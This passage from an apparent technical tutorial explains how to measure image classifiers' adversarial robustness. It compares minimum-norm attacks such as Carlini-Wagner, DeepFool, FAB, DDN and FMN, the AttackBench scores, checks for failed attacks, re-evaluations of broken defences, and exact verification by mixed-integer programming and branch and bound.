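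The correlation is less precise than a sample of 42 would usually make it, because many of the encoders are closely related. When the researchers resampled whole families of encoders, the 95% interval ran from 0.42 to 0.95. The correlation was still high in other checks, at 0.882 on 11 encoders outside the original set and 0.797 when the competitor could change during the attack. Drift also predicted the losses between 10 and 100 steps of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, with a correlation of 0.833. In that test, ConvNeXt-Small, a convolutional network, fell from 55.5% at 10 steps to 28.0% at 100, so 10 steps are too few even with Auto-PGD's step rule.

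The study doesn't estimate robust accuracy. The attack uses only one competing class, so it can miss a flip to another. Huang and colleagues also compared only the final points of their PGD runs, so they may have discarded flips that occurred at earlier steps. Drift can show which models need a longer attack, but not how many labels that attack will flip.

The results also apply mainly to fragile models at small budgets. None of the 42 encoders had been trained for adversarial robustness, and the researchers chose budgets at which enough predictions would survive 10 steps for the encoders to differ. Their main ℓ∞ budget was 0.375/255, about a twentieth of the usual 8/255. At 1/255, few predictions survived even the short attack, so the correlation between drift and later losses was only 0.388. Four other encoders with robust training lost no accuracy between 10 and 200 steps at the main ℓ2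 budget, because their clean margins were much larger than those of matched ordinary encoders.

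## Searching for the smallest flipping perturbation directly

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that flips the label, whose size is r, without fixing a budget first. This removes the budget gap, but the attack still relies on a surrogate loss and local search, so the size of the perturbation it finds is only an upper bound on r.

An example with a curved boundary helps to compare the methods. Suppose that a two-class classifier has the margin

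m(δ) = δ₂ + 0.2δ₁ + 2δ₁² − 1

The margin of the unaltered input is −1. The smallest perturbation that flips the label, measured in ℓ2, is (0.57, 0.23), with norm r = 0.617. The gradient at the unaltered input is (0.2, 1), which points in a quite different direction.

### Adding a penalty for size

For a chosen wrong label t, Szegedy and colleagues minimised the weighted sum

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

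over all valid images. Their optimiser was L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates curvature from recent gradients. A large c keeps the perturbation short, possibly too short to change the label, so the best result comes from the largest c that still produces label t. The paper asks for the smallest such c, which is the wrong way round, and a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), repeats the slip by raising c until a flip appears.

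Szegedy and colleagues' remark that the method is exact for convex losses also needs a qualification when there are three or more classes. The linear classifier on which a perfect cross-entropy solver fails has a convex loss for each target class, and its smallest flip has length 0.707. With cross-entropy for class 3 as the loss, the first flip as c is lowered occurs at (0.61, 0.39), which has length 0.725. This flip is longer because lowering class 2's score also reduces the loss, which turns the perturbation away from the shortest direction. The objective gap therefore remains, but it is 2.5%, compared with 41% for the untargeted loss.

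Carlini and Wagner put the weight on the other term and replaced the loss:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ)

Here f is meant to be zero or less exactly when the classifier returns label t. A small c now favours short perturbations, and the attack searches for the smallest c that produces a flip. In the curved example, take f = max(−m, 0). At c = 0.45 the minimiser is (0.45, 0.225), which leaves the label unchanged. At c = 0.46 the minimiser is the smallest perturbation that flips the label. On a network, gradient descent may not find the minimiser, and one value of c may not suit the whole search. On MNIST, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the one found with the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%.

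Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f on 1,000 MNIST instances. For each, they tried 20 values of c, with 10,000 gradient steps per value. The table gives the mean ℓ2 size of the flips and the success rate, both for the easiest wrong class to reach and for a random wrong class. "Lead" means the score of the strongest other class minus the score of t.

| Flip term f | Easiest class: size | Success | Random class: size | Success |
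|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for t | 2.46 | 100% | 4.35 | 100% |
| Lead in probability, cut off at zero | 4.55 | 80% | 3.22 | 44% |
| Lead in probability, smoothed | 4.54 | 77% | 3.47 | 44% |
| 0.5 minus t's probability, cut off at zero | 5.01 | 86% | 4.03 | 55% |
| Shifted logarithm of t's probability | 1.97 | 100% | 3.58 | 100% |
| Lead in logits, cut off at zero | 1.94 | 100% | 3.47 | 100% |
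| Lead in logits, smoothed | 1.96 | 100% | 3.53 | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks. For a random class, the probability lead appears to do better than the logit lead (3.22 against 3.47) because its mean leaves out the more than half of instances on which it failed, presumably the harder ones.

The probability terms fail because they are almost flat at the original image. Carlini and Wagner report an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ there and 2⁻¹ at the closest flip. A weight large enough to start the search is then far too large near the boundary, where it makes the probability term outweigh the size term. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because the gradient of −log p_t stays large when p_t is tiny. Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to it and call it the worst performer, but in their experiments it never failed, and its flips were 18 to 34% longer than those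 of the clipped logit lead across all settings.

Two practical details affect the perturbation sizes that such an attack finds. The gradient of ‖δ‖∞ acts only on the largest coordinate, so two large coordinates can alternately grow and shrink without progress. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalise every coordinate by the amount it exceeds a threshold τ, and lower τ by 10% whenever all coordinates are below it. Rounding pixels to the 256 levels of an image file can also undo a minimal flip, because the perturbed image lies almost on the decision boundary. They repair such cases by changing one pixel at a time, which never failed in their tests.

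### Projecting onto a linearised boundary

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the closest point on each boundary, so no search over c is needed. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) bases an attack on this formula. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats these steps until the label changes.

One step works as follows. For each wrong class k, let m_k be its logit minus the true class's logit, and let w_k be the gradient of m_k. The estimated ℓ2 distance to that class's boundary is |m_k|/‖w_k‖₂. DeepFool picks the class l with the smallest distance and adds

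(|m_l| / ‖w_l‖₂²)·w_l

The linear classifier introduced earlier, with logits 3x₁, 4x₂ and 0, shows why the distance to the decision boundary matters more than the logits. At the input (0.6, −0.1), the logits are 1.8, −0.4 and 0, and the true class is class 1.

| Wrong class k | m_k | w_k | Length of w_k | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.2 | (−3, 4) | 5 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −1.8 | (−3, 0) | 3 | 0.60 |

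Class 2 is nearer than class 3, even though class 3 has the higher logit, because class 2's logit gains on class 1's faster as the input moves. The step is (2.2/25)·(−3, 4) = (−0.264, 0.352), which leads to (0.336, 0.252), where classes 1 and 2 tie with logits of 1.008. Reaching the boundary with class 3 would take a perturbation 36% longer. Under ℓ∞ the distance becomes |m_k|/‖w_k‖₁, as in the two-class case, and the step to class 2 is (−0.314, 0.314).

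These steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02 to cross it. For a linear classifier, the result is 2% longer than r.

On the curved example, the first step is (0.19, 0.96). It flips the label, so DeepFool stops there. The step's length is 0.98, which is 59% above r even before the final multiplication. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the algorithm is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. Each step is the shortest from the current point, but the sum of the steps may not be the shortest from the original input, and the search ends at the first flip.

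In their experiments, DeepFool nevertheless matched or beat L-BFGS. On one CIFAR-10 network, its perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 norm, compared with 2.4% for L-BFGS, and took 1.1 seconds to compute instead of more than 50. FGSM needed 12%, but the comparison disadvantaged FGSM because it used one ε for every image, large enough to flip 90% of them, and measured an ℓ∞ method in ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner's attack later found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, with mean ℓ2 norms of 1.36 against 2.11 on MNIST, 0.17 against 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.32 against 0.91 on ImageNet.

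The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein published in 2020, corrects DeepFool's drift away from the original input. At each iterate it linearises the boundary once, then projects both the current point and the original input onto it. Writing d for the move that projects the current point xᵢ, and d₀ for the move that projects the original x, the update is

xᵢ₊₁ = (1 − α)(xᵢ + ηd) + α(x + ηd₀)

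The weight α increases with the current point's distance from the linearised boundary, up to a fixed maximum. Setting η slightly above 1 moves the point across the boundary. After the label flips, FAB moves the point back towards the original input and continues.

In the curved example, the second projection gives a shorter flip. Linearising again at DeepFool's flip and projecting the original input onto the new line gives (0.54, 0.55), a flip of length 0.77 instead of 0.98. FAB's update moves towards this point but does not jump all the way to it. Each step needs a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation when there are many classes.

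### Shrinking and growing a radius

Another way to keep searching after a flip is to shrink the ball. The attack DDN, from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), adjusts the ball's radius at every gradient step. If the current perturbation flips the label, DDN shrinks the radius by a fixed fraction; otherwise it increases the radius by the same fraction. It then steps along the normalised gradient and rescales the perturbation so that its norm equals the new radius.

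The table shows a search of this kind on the curved example, with a starting radius of 1, radius changes of 10% and gradient steps of 0.3. The search uses the gradient of the margin, while DDN uses the gradient of cross-entropy, but with two classes both gradients point the same way.

| Step | Radius | δ | Margin | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | (0.22, 1.08) | 0.21 | yes |
| 2 | 0.990 | (0.32, 0.94) | 0.20 | yes |
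| 4 | 0.802 | (0.47, 0.65) | 0.18 | yes |
| 6 | 0.650 | (0.49, 0.42) | 0.01 | yes |
| 7 | 0.585 | (0.48, 0.34) | −0.11 | no |
| 8 | 0.643 | (0.55, 0.34) | 0.04 | yes |

By the second step, the search has reached about the distance at which DeepFool stops. It then turns towards the nearer part of the boundary as the radius shrinks, and after eight steps the smallest flipping perturbation found is 4% longer than r. From then on, shrinking the radius once and growing it once multiplies it by 0.99, so progress is slow.

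On MNIST, DDN found perturbations within 5% of the size of those found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, using 100 iterations instead of 54,007. Most of the extra iterations come from the attack's search over c, which restarts the whole optimisation for each value, whereas DDN adjusts its radius during a single run.

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* extends the idea to other norms in an attack called FMN. Until it has found a flip, FMN sets its radius with the same linear estimate as DeepFool:

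ε = ‖δ‖ − m/‖g‖*

Here m is the margin, which is still negative, g is its gradient, and ‖g‖* is the ℓ2 norm of g for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of its absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. FMN therefore needs no starting radius. Once it has found a flip, it multiplies the radius by 1 + γ after each failure and by 1 − γ after each flip. After a flip, it also caps the radius at the size of the smallest flipping perturbation found so far. The fraction γ decays to almost zero during the run, which reduces the oscillation around the boundary.

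FMN moves the perturbation along the gradient of the margin and projects it back onto the ball only if it has left it. DDN instead rescales the perturbation to the full radius, which works in ℓ2 but restricts the search in norms that favour changing few pixels. FMN can also start from an image of another class, after a short bisection along the line between that image and the original input.

### Walking along the boundary

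Brendel, Rauber and colleagues begin with a point that the classifier already gets wrong, such as a test image of another class. Ten bisection steps along the line to the original input bring it close to the boundary. Each later update u solves a small problem of its own:

minimise ‖δ + u‖ subject to g·u = −m and ‖u‖ ≤ ρ

The equality constraint keeps the point on the linearised boundary. The limit ρ keeps the update within a region where the linear estimate is reliable, and a further constraint keeps the pixels valid. The method needs no weight c, but each step takes more computation than a simple gradient step.

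The starting point can determine which perturbation the search finds. In the curved example, a start at (1, 1) meets the boundary at a distance of 0.66 and then follows it to the smallest flip, at 0.617. A start at (−1, 1) meets the boundary at 0.76 and follows it to (−0.66, 0.27), at a distance of 0.71. The walk ends there, 15% above r, because every neighbouring boundary point is further from the original input. An evaluator can try several starts and keep the smallest result, but can't tell from the algorithm whether another start would do better.

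### How much the estimates differ

FMN's evaluation compared these attacks on 1,000 test images per dataset, with at least 1,000 runs of the classifier per attack. It tuned them in two ways. One ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image, with different settings or starting points, and kept the smallest perturbation that flipped the label. The other used one setting for all images. The table gives median ℓ2 perturbation sizes, with per-image tuning before the slash and the single setting after it. Two of the networks come from Mądry and colleagues. The third is an MNIST network trained so that a verifier can prove its robustness.

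| Attack | CIFAR-10, Mądry | MNIST, Mądry | MNIST, verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.67 / 0.86 | 4.22 / 5.15 | more than half failed |
| FAB | 0.66 / 0.77 | 1.36 / 1.59 | 2.97 / 16.30 |
| Brendel and colleagues | 0.63 / 0.86 | 1.34 / 1.82 | 1.61 / 4.57 |
| DDN | 0.64 / 0.66 | 1.71 / 2.01 | 0.79 / 1.15 |
| FMN | 0.61 / 0.67 | 1.23 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 1.56 |

On the CIFAR-10 network, careful tuning brings all five attacks within 10% of one another. On the verifiable network, the same tuning leaves FAB's median almost four times DDN's, and with a single setting FAB's median is fourteen times DDN's. An evaluator who ran only FAB would have greatly overstated the typical distance, even though every flip it found was genuine. According to FMN's evaluation, noisy gradients and flat regions around the unaltered images may explain FMN's weaker result on the verifiable network.

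Across the three networks and two tuning procedures in this table, FMN and DDN each have the smallest median perturbation three times, so an attack that adjusts a radius does best in every case.

All of these methods are approximate because the flip term or margin that guides them is a surrogate for the label, the boundary curves away from its linear estimate, and each search uses only the slope near its own path. They differ in how well they recover when the first flip they find is a poor one.

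### Repeating a fixed-budget attack

An evaluator can also estimate r by running a fixed-budget attack at several values of ε, using the link described in the first section between the two problems. Cinà and colleagues describe a practical version in AttackBench. The search starts at ε = 1/255 for ℓ∞, or at 1 for ℓ2. It doubles the budget after a failure and halves it after a success until it has found one budget that fails and one that succeeds, then bisects the interval between them.

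Suppose an image has r = 5.3/255 and the attack always finds a label-changing perturbation when the budget allows one. In units of 1/255, the search tests 1, 2, 4 and 8, then 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25, 5.375 and 5.3125. After these ten attacks, it has narrowed r to between 5.25 and 5.3125. If the attack had wrongly failed at 6, the search would never have tested a smaller budget. After a similar failure, a radius search such as FMN's enlarges the radius slightly and tries again from its current point.

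The compute required depends on how much of the curve of robust accuracy against ε the evaluator needs. One minimum-norm run gives a perturbation size for every image, and so an estimate of the whole curve. If five images have sizes of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9, where 0 means the classifier already gets the image wrong, the estimate is 80% at ε = 0.1, 60% at 0.3 and 20% at 0.5. A fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each of these budgets. If the evaluator needs only one budget, though, a fixed-budget attack can use every step to search within it, while a minimum-norm attack uses many of its steps to shrink perturbations that already flip the label within that budget.

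This advantage doesn't guarantee a stronger result. FMN's evaluation also compared it with PGD on two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 runs of the classifier for each attack. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.15, FMN flipped 65.8% and 66.2% of the images on the two networks, and PGD flipped 61.7% and 61.4%. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0004, FMN flipped 55.2% and PGD 51.0% on one network, and both flipped 49.0% on the other. The PGD in this test used a fixed step size, and neither network had any defence, so the result is weak evidence about how FMN compares with Auto-PGD on robust models.

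### AttackBench

AttackBench tests both kinds of attack under the same limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 gradient steps. Fixed-budget attacks must fit their ten-step search over ε into this limit. Cinà and colleagues ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and a selection of them on four ImageNet models. Their software wraps the classifier, counts the passes and records the smallest perturbation the attack tries that changes the label, so an attack isn't penalised for returning a worse one.

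Since r is unknown, the benchmark measures each attack against the smallest flip that any of the attacks found for each image. Let d be the size that one attack found, d* the smallest known size, and ε₀ the largest d* in the test set. The score compares areas under the curves of robust accuracy, which works out as

Σ(ε₀ − min(d, ε₀)) / Σ(ε₀ − d*)

with both sums over the correctly classified images. A score of 1, or 100%, means that the attack matched the best known size on every image that counts.

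Suppose the best known sizes for three images are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and an attack finds 0.25, 0.5 and 1.4. Its score is (0.75 + 0.5 + 0)/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0) = 96%. The large miss on the third image doesn't lower the score, because ε₀ is that image's best known size. If we add a fourth image on which every attack finds a size of 10, the score rises to 98%, although the attack has done no better on the other three. A score of 96% therefore doesn't mean that perturbations are 4% too long, and a few very robust images can push all the scores towards 100%.

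The ranking depends on the norm. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, DDN and Auto-PGD both scored 92.9%, targeted Auto-PGD scored 92.2%, and FMN came fifth with 90.8%. In ℓ∞, fixed-budget attacks took the first four places, with targeted Auto-PGD at 97.6%, ordinary Auto-PGD at 97.5%, and then two other forms of PGD. The best minimum-norm attack, a primal-dual method called PDPGD, scored 90.8%. On ImageNet the differences in ℓ∞ were small, with targeted Auto-PGD at 99.2% and PDPGD and FMN at about 98%.

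So a good fixed-budget attack can measure distance as well as a dedicated method, even with only about a hundred gradient steps at each budget. But it can take longer. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD took 709 seconds and DDN took 278.

The quality of the code mattered as much as the choice of method. In ℓ1, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in its original implementation but about 26% in the ART library, where five restarts per budget used up the passes before the search could reach small budgets. On ImageNet in ℓ2, one implementation of Auto-PGD scored 95.9% and another 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the better one used the logit ratio and the other cross-entropy, but they did not test the loss separately. Foolbox's version of the attack by Brendel and colleagues found a flip for only 38% of images in ℓ2, although the same method did well in FMN's evaluation, where it was given starting points.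 If a classifier can return more than one label, every image has a flip at some distance, so a success rate well below 100% with no limit on perturbation size points to a faulty set-up.

### Which search for which purpose

For ℓ2 distance, DDN is a good first choice because it led AttackBench's ranking and needed little tuning in the FMN paper's evaluation. For ℓ∞, targeted Auto-PGD inside a search over ε has the strongest support, and FMN is a faster alternative. With either norm, it helps to run a second attack from another family and keep the smaller label-changing perturbation for each image. No attack in the benchmark scored 100%, so for each attack there were some images on which another found a smaller perturbation.

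A fixed-budget attack is the natural main tool for testing a stated budget. A minimum-norm attack is a useful addition because it searches differently, and FAB plays this role in AutoAttack. The sizes of the perturbations it finds also show how close the result was. A flip at 7.9/255 and one at 1/255 both count against a classifier at a budget of 8/255, but only the second would still count at 4/255.

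Some attackers need perturbations that also fool a network they can't inspect. The smallest flipping perturbation is poorly suited to this, because it barely crosses one network's boundary and another network's boundary lies elsewhere. Szegedy and colleagues trained two similar MNIST networks and, for each network, perturbed images until it misclassified all of them. The images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time, while those made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time.

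Carlini and Wagner's attack handles this with a confidence setting, κ, in its flip term:

f = max(strongest other logit − logit of t, −κ)

With κ = 0, the term stops falling once t's logit equals the largest of the others. With a larger κ, it keeps falling until t's logit is κ above the largest of the others. This requires a longer perturbation. In the three-class linear example, each unit of κ adds 0.2 to a smallest flip of 0.44. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data and found that the share of adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other rose steadily with κ, to nearly 100% at κ = 20. Transfer to a network protected by defensive distillation, a training method that greatly enlarges the logits, required κ = 40.

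A fixed-budget attack that keeps maximising the margin after the first flip also produces confident errors, and it keeps the perturbation within a known size limit. An attack meant to transfer to other models should therefore continue past the first flip and keep the misclassified iterate with the largest margin.

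## When no flip is found: a failed attack or a robust input

Any of these attacks can end without a flip, either because no perturbation in the norm ball changes the label or because the search missed one that does. Many kinds of failure can show up in a log of the run, but a clean log doesn't prove robustness. Proof requires a verifier, a program that accounts for every perturbation in the ball instead of following one path through it. Verifiers are slow, so it makes sense to check the attack first.

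### Checking the attack

| Question | Warning sign | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|
| Does the loss rise? | Zero, missing or erratic gradients | Solver |
| Does it rise without a flip? | Final cross-entropy below log 2 | Solver, if a flip exists |
| | Final cross-entropy between log 2 and log K | Objective or solver |
| Did any intermediate point flip? | The attack found a flip and dropped it | Objective, if cross-entropy kept rising |
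| Does a larger budget flip the label? | The label flips just above ε | Budget |
| | The label survives even a huge budget | Solver |
| Does an attack without the model's gradients do better? | It flips labels that the gradient attack missed | Solver |

If the loss doesn't rise, the gradient is the first thing to check. Pintor and colleagues flag an input when its loss gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it. One cause is the floating-point underflow described earlier. Another is a processing step without a useful derivative, such as JPEG compression before the network. The attacker can keep that step when computing the output but replace its derivative with the identity matrix, as if the step returned its input unchanged. This gives a usable direction as long as the step alters the image only slightly.

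A gradient can also exist but be useless. To detect this, Pintor and colleagues draw 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 of the input and average the relative change in the loss. If the change is 10% or more, the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the gradient at nearby points. The usual remedy is to average the gradient over many random perturbations. Pintor and colleagues run both tests on ten images before the full attack, because without usable gradients the attack would waste computation on the remaining images.

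If the loss rises but the label stays the same, the final loss helps narrow down the cause. Suppose the loss is cross-entropy and there are ten classes. Every flip then has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the attack ends at 0.5 and the ball contains a flip, the solver stopped too early, because that flip has a higher loss than the attack reached. If the attack ends at 1.5, the solver may have stopped too early, or it may have maximised the loss and found an unflipped input with a higher loss than any flip in the ball.

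A second run that maximises the margin can help tell these cases apart. If it finds a flip, the evaluator computes the cross-entropy there and compares it with the highest value from the first run. A higher value at the flip proves that the first run missed the maximum, which is a solver gap. A lower value suggests an objective gap, as in the three-class classifier where maximising cross-entropy misses the flip. On a real network, a lower value doesn't prove an objective gap, because the ball might contain another flip with a higher loss than either point.

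The log may also contain one of the silent successes described earlier, where the search flipped the label but ended at an unflipped point. If cross-entropy was higher at the final point than at the flip, the objective led the search away from the flip. If it was lower, a step was probably too long.

### Larger budgets and other attacks

An attack with no limit on perturbation size should flip every label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 is already enough for most images, because it allows any image to be changed into the same uniform grey image, with all pixels at 0.5. The classifier gives that grey image a single label, so with ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy at this budget is higher, the attack missed some flips.

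The objective gap rarely explains such a failure. As shown earlier, a perfect cross-entropy solver can miss flips only if all of them have margins below log(K − 1), which is 2.20 for ten classes. A huge ball usually contains ordinary images of other classes. If even one of them has a margin of 2.20 or more over the original label, the loss is highest at a flip, so an attack that finds no flip has failed to maximise the loss.

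Pintor and colleagues ran this test with Auto-PGD on six published defences, using ten images for each. On five of the defences, between two and five labels stayed the same even with an unlimited budget, and on the sixth all ten did. They conclude that all six robustness estimates are unreliable. The test proves that the search fails somewhere, but that may happen far from the original image, so the test doesn't show that the attack missed flips within 8/255, the budget in the original estimates.

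Testing a slightly larger budget is also informative. If an attack fails at the chosen budget of 8/255 but flips the label at 9/255, the classifier is barely robust at 8/255, if at all.

The last check is to run an attack that doesn't use the model's gradients. A gradient attack has more information, so it should normally do better. If it does worse, the gradients are probably misleading. The RobustBench leaderboard flags a model when the gradient-free Square Attack lowers accuracy further than Auto-PGD and FAB. Pintor and colleagues warn that the absence of a flag means little, since finding flips without gradients is harder and takes more computation.

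Some gradient-free attacks exploit the structure of the network instead. The units in a ReLU network compute ReLU(v) = max(v, 0), so the network is linear within each of many regions of the input space. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, optimise directly over these regions. They argue that defences which only distort the loss surface affect their attack less.

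An evaluator can also compute perturbations on a similar network and transfer them to the model being tested. One defence compressed images with JPEG before classifying them. A direct attack left its accuracy at 85%, while perturbations computed on the undefended network lowered it to 74%. The transferred attack did better, which was a sign that the direct attack had no usable gradient. After Pintor and colleagues replaced the missing derivatives and maximised the confidence of the wrong prediction, accuracy fell to 1%.

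### Defences that failed a corrected attack

Pintor and colleagues re-evaluated seven defences, including the JPEG defence, because others had already shown that the defences' original results were wrong. The table gives each defence's percentage accuracy under attack on 100 test images. For the JPEG defence, all columns except the last show results for transferred attacks.

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, logit ratio | Corrected attack |
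|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 99 | 0 | 1 |
| k-winners-take-all | 67 | 35 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Ensemble diversity | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector of adversarial examples | 77 | 3 | 68 | 1 |
| JPEG compression | 74 | 51 | 70 | 1 |
| Neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 20 | 3 |

Defensive distillation produces large logits, which made the original attack fail the gradient check, and all ten test images kept their labels under an unlimited budget. Applying the loss to the logits instead of the softmax probabilities lowered accuracy from 95% to 1%, so perturbations that changed the label still existed, and the defence had only stopped the attack from finding them with the original loss.

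The k-winners-take-all network keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps whenever the set of largest activations changes. Its gradients exist, but the loss was unstable around all ten images in the random-point test. The original PGD attack also returned only its last iterate, so on 23% of the images it found a flip at an earlier step but did not report it. Counting those flips would by itself have lowered the reported robustness by up to 23 percentage points.

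The corrected attack averaged the gradient over 2,000 random points, kept the best iterate and ran for more steps. Accuracy fell from 67% to 9%. The loss was still improving on 6% of the images when the attack stopped, and two of ten labels did not change even with no limit on the perturbation size. The classifier's true accuracy under attack is therefore probably below 9%.

Neither version of Auto-PGD would have been enough on its own. The cross-entropy version fails on distillation, and the logit-ratio version fails on the detector. The logit-ratio version also does poorly on neural rejection, a defence that treats suspicious inputs as an extra class. That model gives unfamiliar inputs nearly equal scores, and the ratio divides by the difference between scores. Both versions do badly on k-winners-take-all and on the random transformations, where the attack has to average the gradient.

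Passing every check means only that these known failures are absent. Pintor and colleagues compare the checks to software testing, which can find bugs but can't show there are none.

### How a verifier proves that no flip exists

A small network shows how a proof works and why it can take so long. It has one input coordinate and two classes, and its margin after a perturbation δ is

m(δ) = −1 + 1.25·ReLU(δ) + 2·ReLU(−δ)

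A gradient attack that starts at a positive δ increases δ and first finds a flip at δ = 0.8, so the smallest flipping distance, r, is at most 0.8.

A lower bound has to cover the whole ball. Within a budget ε, neither ReLU can exceed ε, so the margin is at most −1 + 3.25ε. This is negative for every ε below 0.307, so r is at least 0.307. The bound is loose because it treats both ReLUs as active at once, which is impossible here. Splitting the ball into two cases removes the problem:

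- If δ ≥ 0, the second ReLU is zero and the margin is at most −1 + 1.25ε.
- If δ ≤ 0, the first ReLU is zero and the margin is at most −1 + 2ε.

Both bounds stay below zero until ε reaches 0.5, and at δ = −0.5 the margin is zero. So r is 0.5, and the flip found by the attack was 60% farther away than that.

On a larger network, each run of the verifier determines whether a flip exists at a given ε, and a binary search over ε finds r to any chosen precision. In the example, the verifier would prove that no flip exists at 0.4 and return one at 0.6, so r lies between them. This is the same bisection as in the first section, except that both ends of the interval are now proven.

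Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turn the question into a problem that standard optimisation software can solve. Suppose that a ReLU has input v and output h, and that v can range from a negative number l to a positive number u within the ball. They introduce a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ v − l(1 − a)

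With a = 0 these conditions force h to be 0, and with a = 1 they force h to equal v. The other layers of such a network are mostly linear already. The software searches for switch settings and an input in the ball that give a wrong class the highest logit. If no such combination exists, no perturbation within that budget changes the label.

With n undecided ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations. The general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size. Many cases are much easier than the worst one, because the verifier doesn't need a switch for a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the ball. Tjeng and colleagues compared two convolutional networks that had the same 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. One averaged 121 undecided ReLUs per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the other averaged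 546 and took 136 seconds.

### Relaxation and branch and bound

A verifier can save time by letting each switch take any value between 0 and 1. The relaxed problem allows every output that the real network can produce and some that it can't. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) builds on this idea. If no output in the enlarged set changes the label, no perturbation in the ball can change it. If some output does, the result is inconclusive, because the real network may never produce that output.

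Tjeng and colleagues call a verifier incomplete if it can leave such cases undecided, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. On small MNIST networks with ordinary training, they found that the best lower bound from incomplete verifiers was less than half the true ℓ∞ distance. An incomplete verifier might therefore prove robustness only up to 0.05 for a network that is robust up to 0.1.

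Branch and bound combines relaxation with case splitting. The verifier computes a relaxed bound for the whole ball. If that doesn't settle the question, it splits an undecided ReLU into its two linear cases and bounds each one. It drops every case it proves safe and keeps splitting the rest. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that the method also works for networks without ReLUs, as long as suitable bounds are available.

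The same search can serve as an attack. The verifier described in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) runs the real network on the inputs where the relaxed bound is worst, so any label change it finds is a real flip. The search therefore moves to regions where the bounds still allow a flip, even if the loss gradient at the original image points elsewhere. In the small example, the case δ ≤ 0 has the worse bound, so the verifier would search there first and find the flip that an attack starting on the right misses.

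### Bounds for a whole test set

A verifier and an attack together give lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy, as they do on r. The lower bound is the share of images proved robust, and the upper bound is the share for which no flip has been found. Tjeng and colleagues ran a verifier on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at a budget of 8/255. It ran out of time on 0.31% of the images, so the network's robust accuracy is known only to lie between 22.40% and 22.71%. PGD alone had given an upper bound of 23.48%.

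A much smaller network can be harder to verify. For one MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs, the range at ε = 0.1 was 69.19% to 85.64%. The verifier could rule out none of the wrong classes in advance, and it reached the time limit on 16% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues then set many of the smallest weights to zero, which raised the ordinary error rate only from 4.18% to 4.22%. The range for the new network was 81.74% to 84.97%. The original network's wide range was therefore probably due mainly to the difficulty of the proof, not to many undiscovered flips.

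### The true minimum for 90 attacks

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used the complete verifier Reluplex to measure how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to r. They took ten MNIST images and a network with 72 hidden neurons, and tried to change each image's label to each of the nine wrong ones. For each of these 90 tasks, they started from the flip the attack found, then used Reluplex to search for a closer one by bisection until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

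In ℓ∞, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 tasks. On these, the attack came within about 12% of the provable minimum on average, though in many cases the true minimum was 30 or 40% smaller than the attack's result. Across all 90 tasks, the average improvement is only 6%, but this understates the gap because an unfinished search may not have reached the minimum.

The large errors arose because gradient descent stopped at a local minimum, often after starting in the wrong direction. Moving the starting point a small step from the original image towards the true minimum was enough for the attack to reach it, but small random steps hardly helped. The errors also tended to cluster on particular images. On an adversarially trained version of the network, the true minima for one image of a 9 were 21 to 47% smaller than the attack's results.

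This experiment tests a minimum-norm attack whose flip term matches the label exactly, so it measures only the solver gap. The result is weak evidence about attacks that maximise cross-entropy, although Carlini and colleagues take it as support for Mądry and colleagues' claim that gradient attacks are close to the best possible. The average result supports that claim better than the individual cases do.

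Carlini and colleagues also used the verifier to test a defence. For the 35 tasks that Reluplex finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average smallest distance from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can overturn this result for those images and networks. In seven of these tasks, though, adversarial training reduced the smallest distance, by 12.8% on average. Carlini and colleagues suggest testing new defences this way on small networks, even when the intended network is too large to verify.

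### Counting the flips that PGD misses

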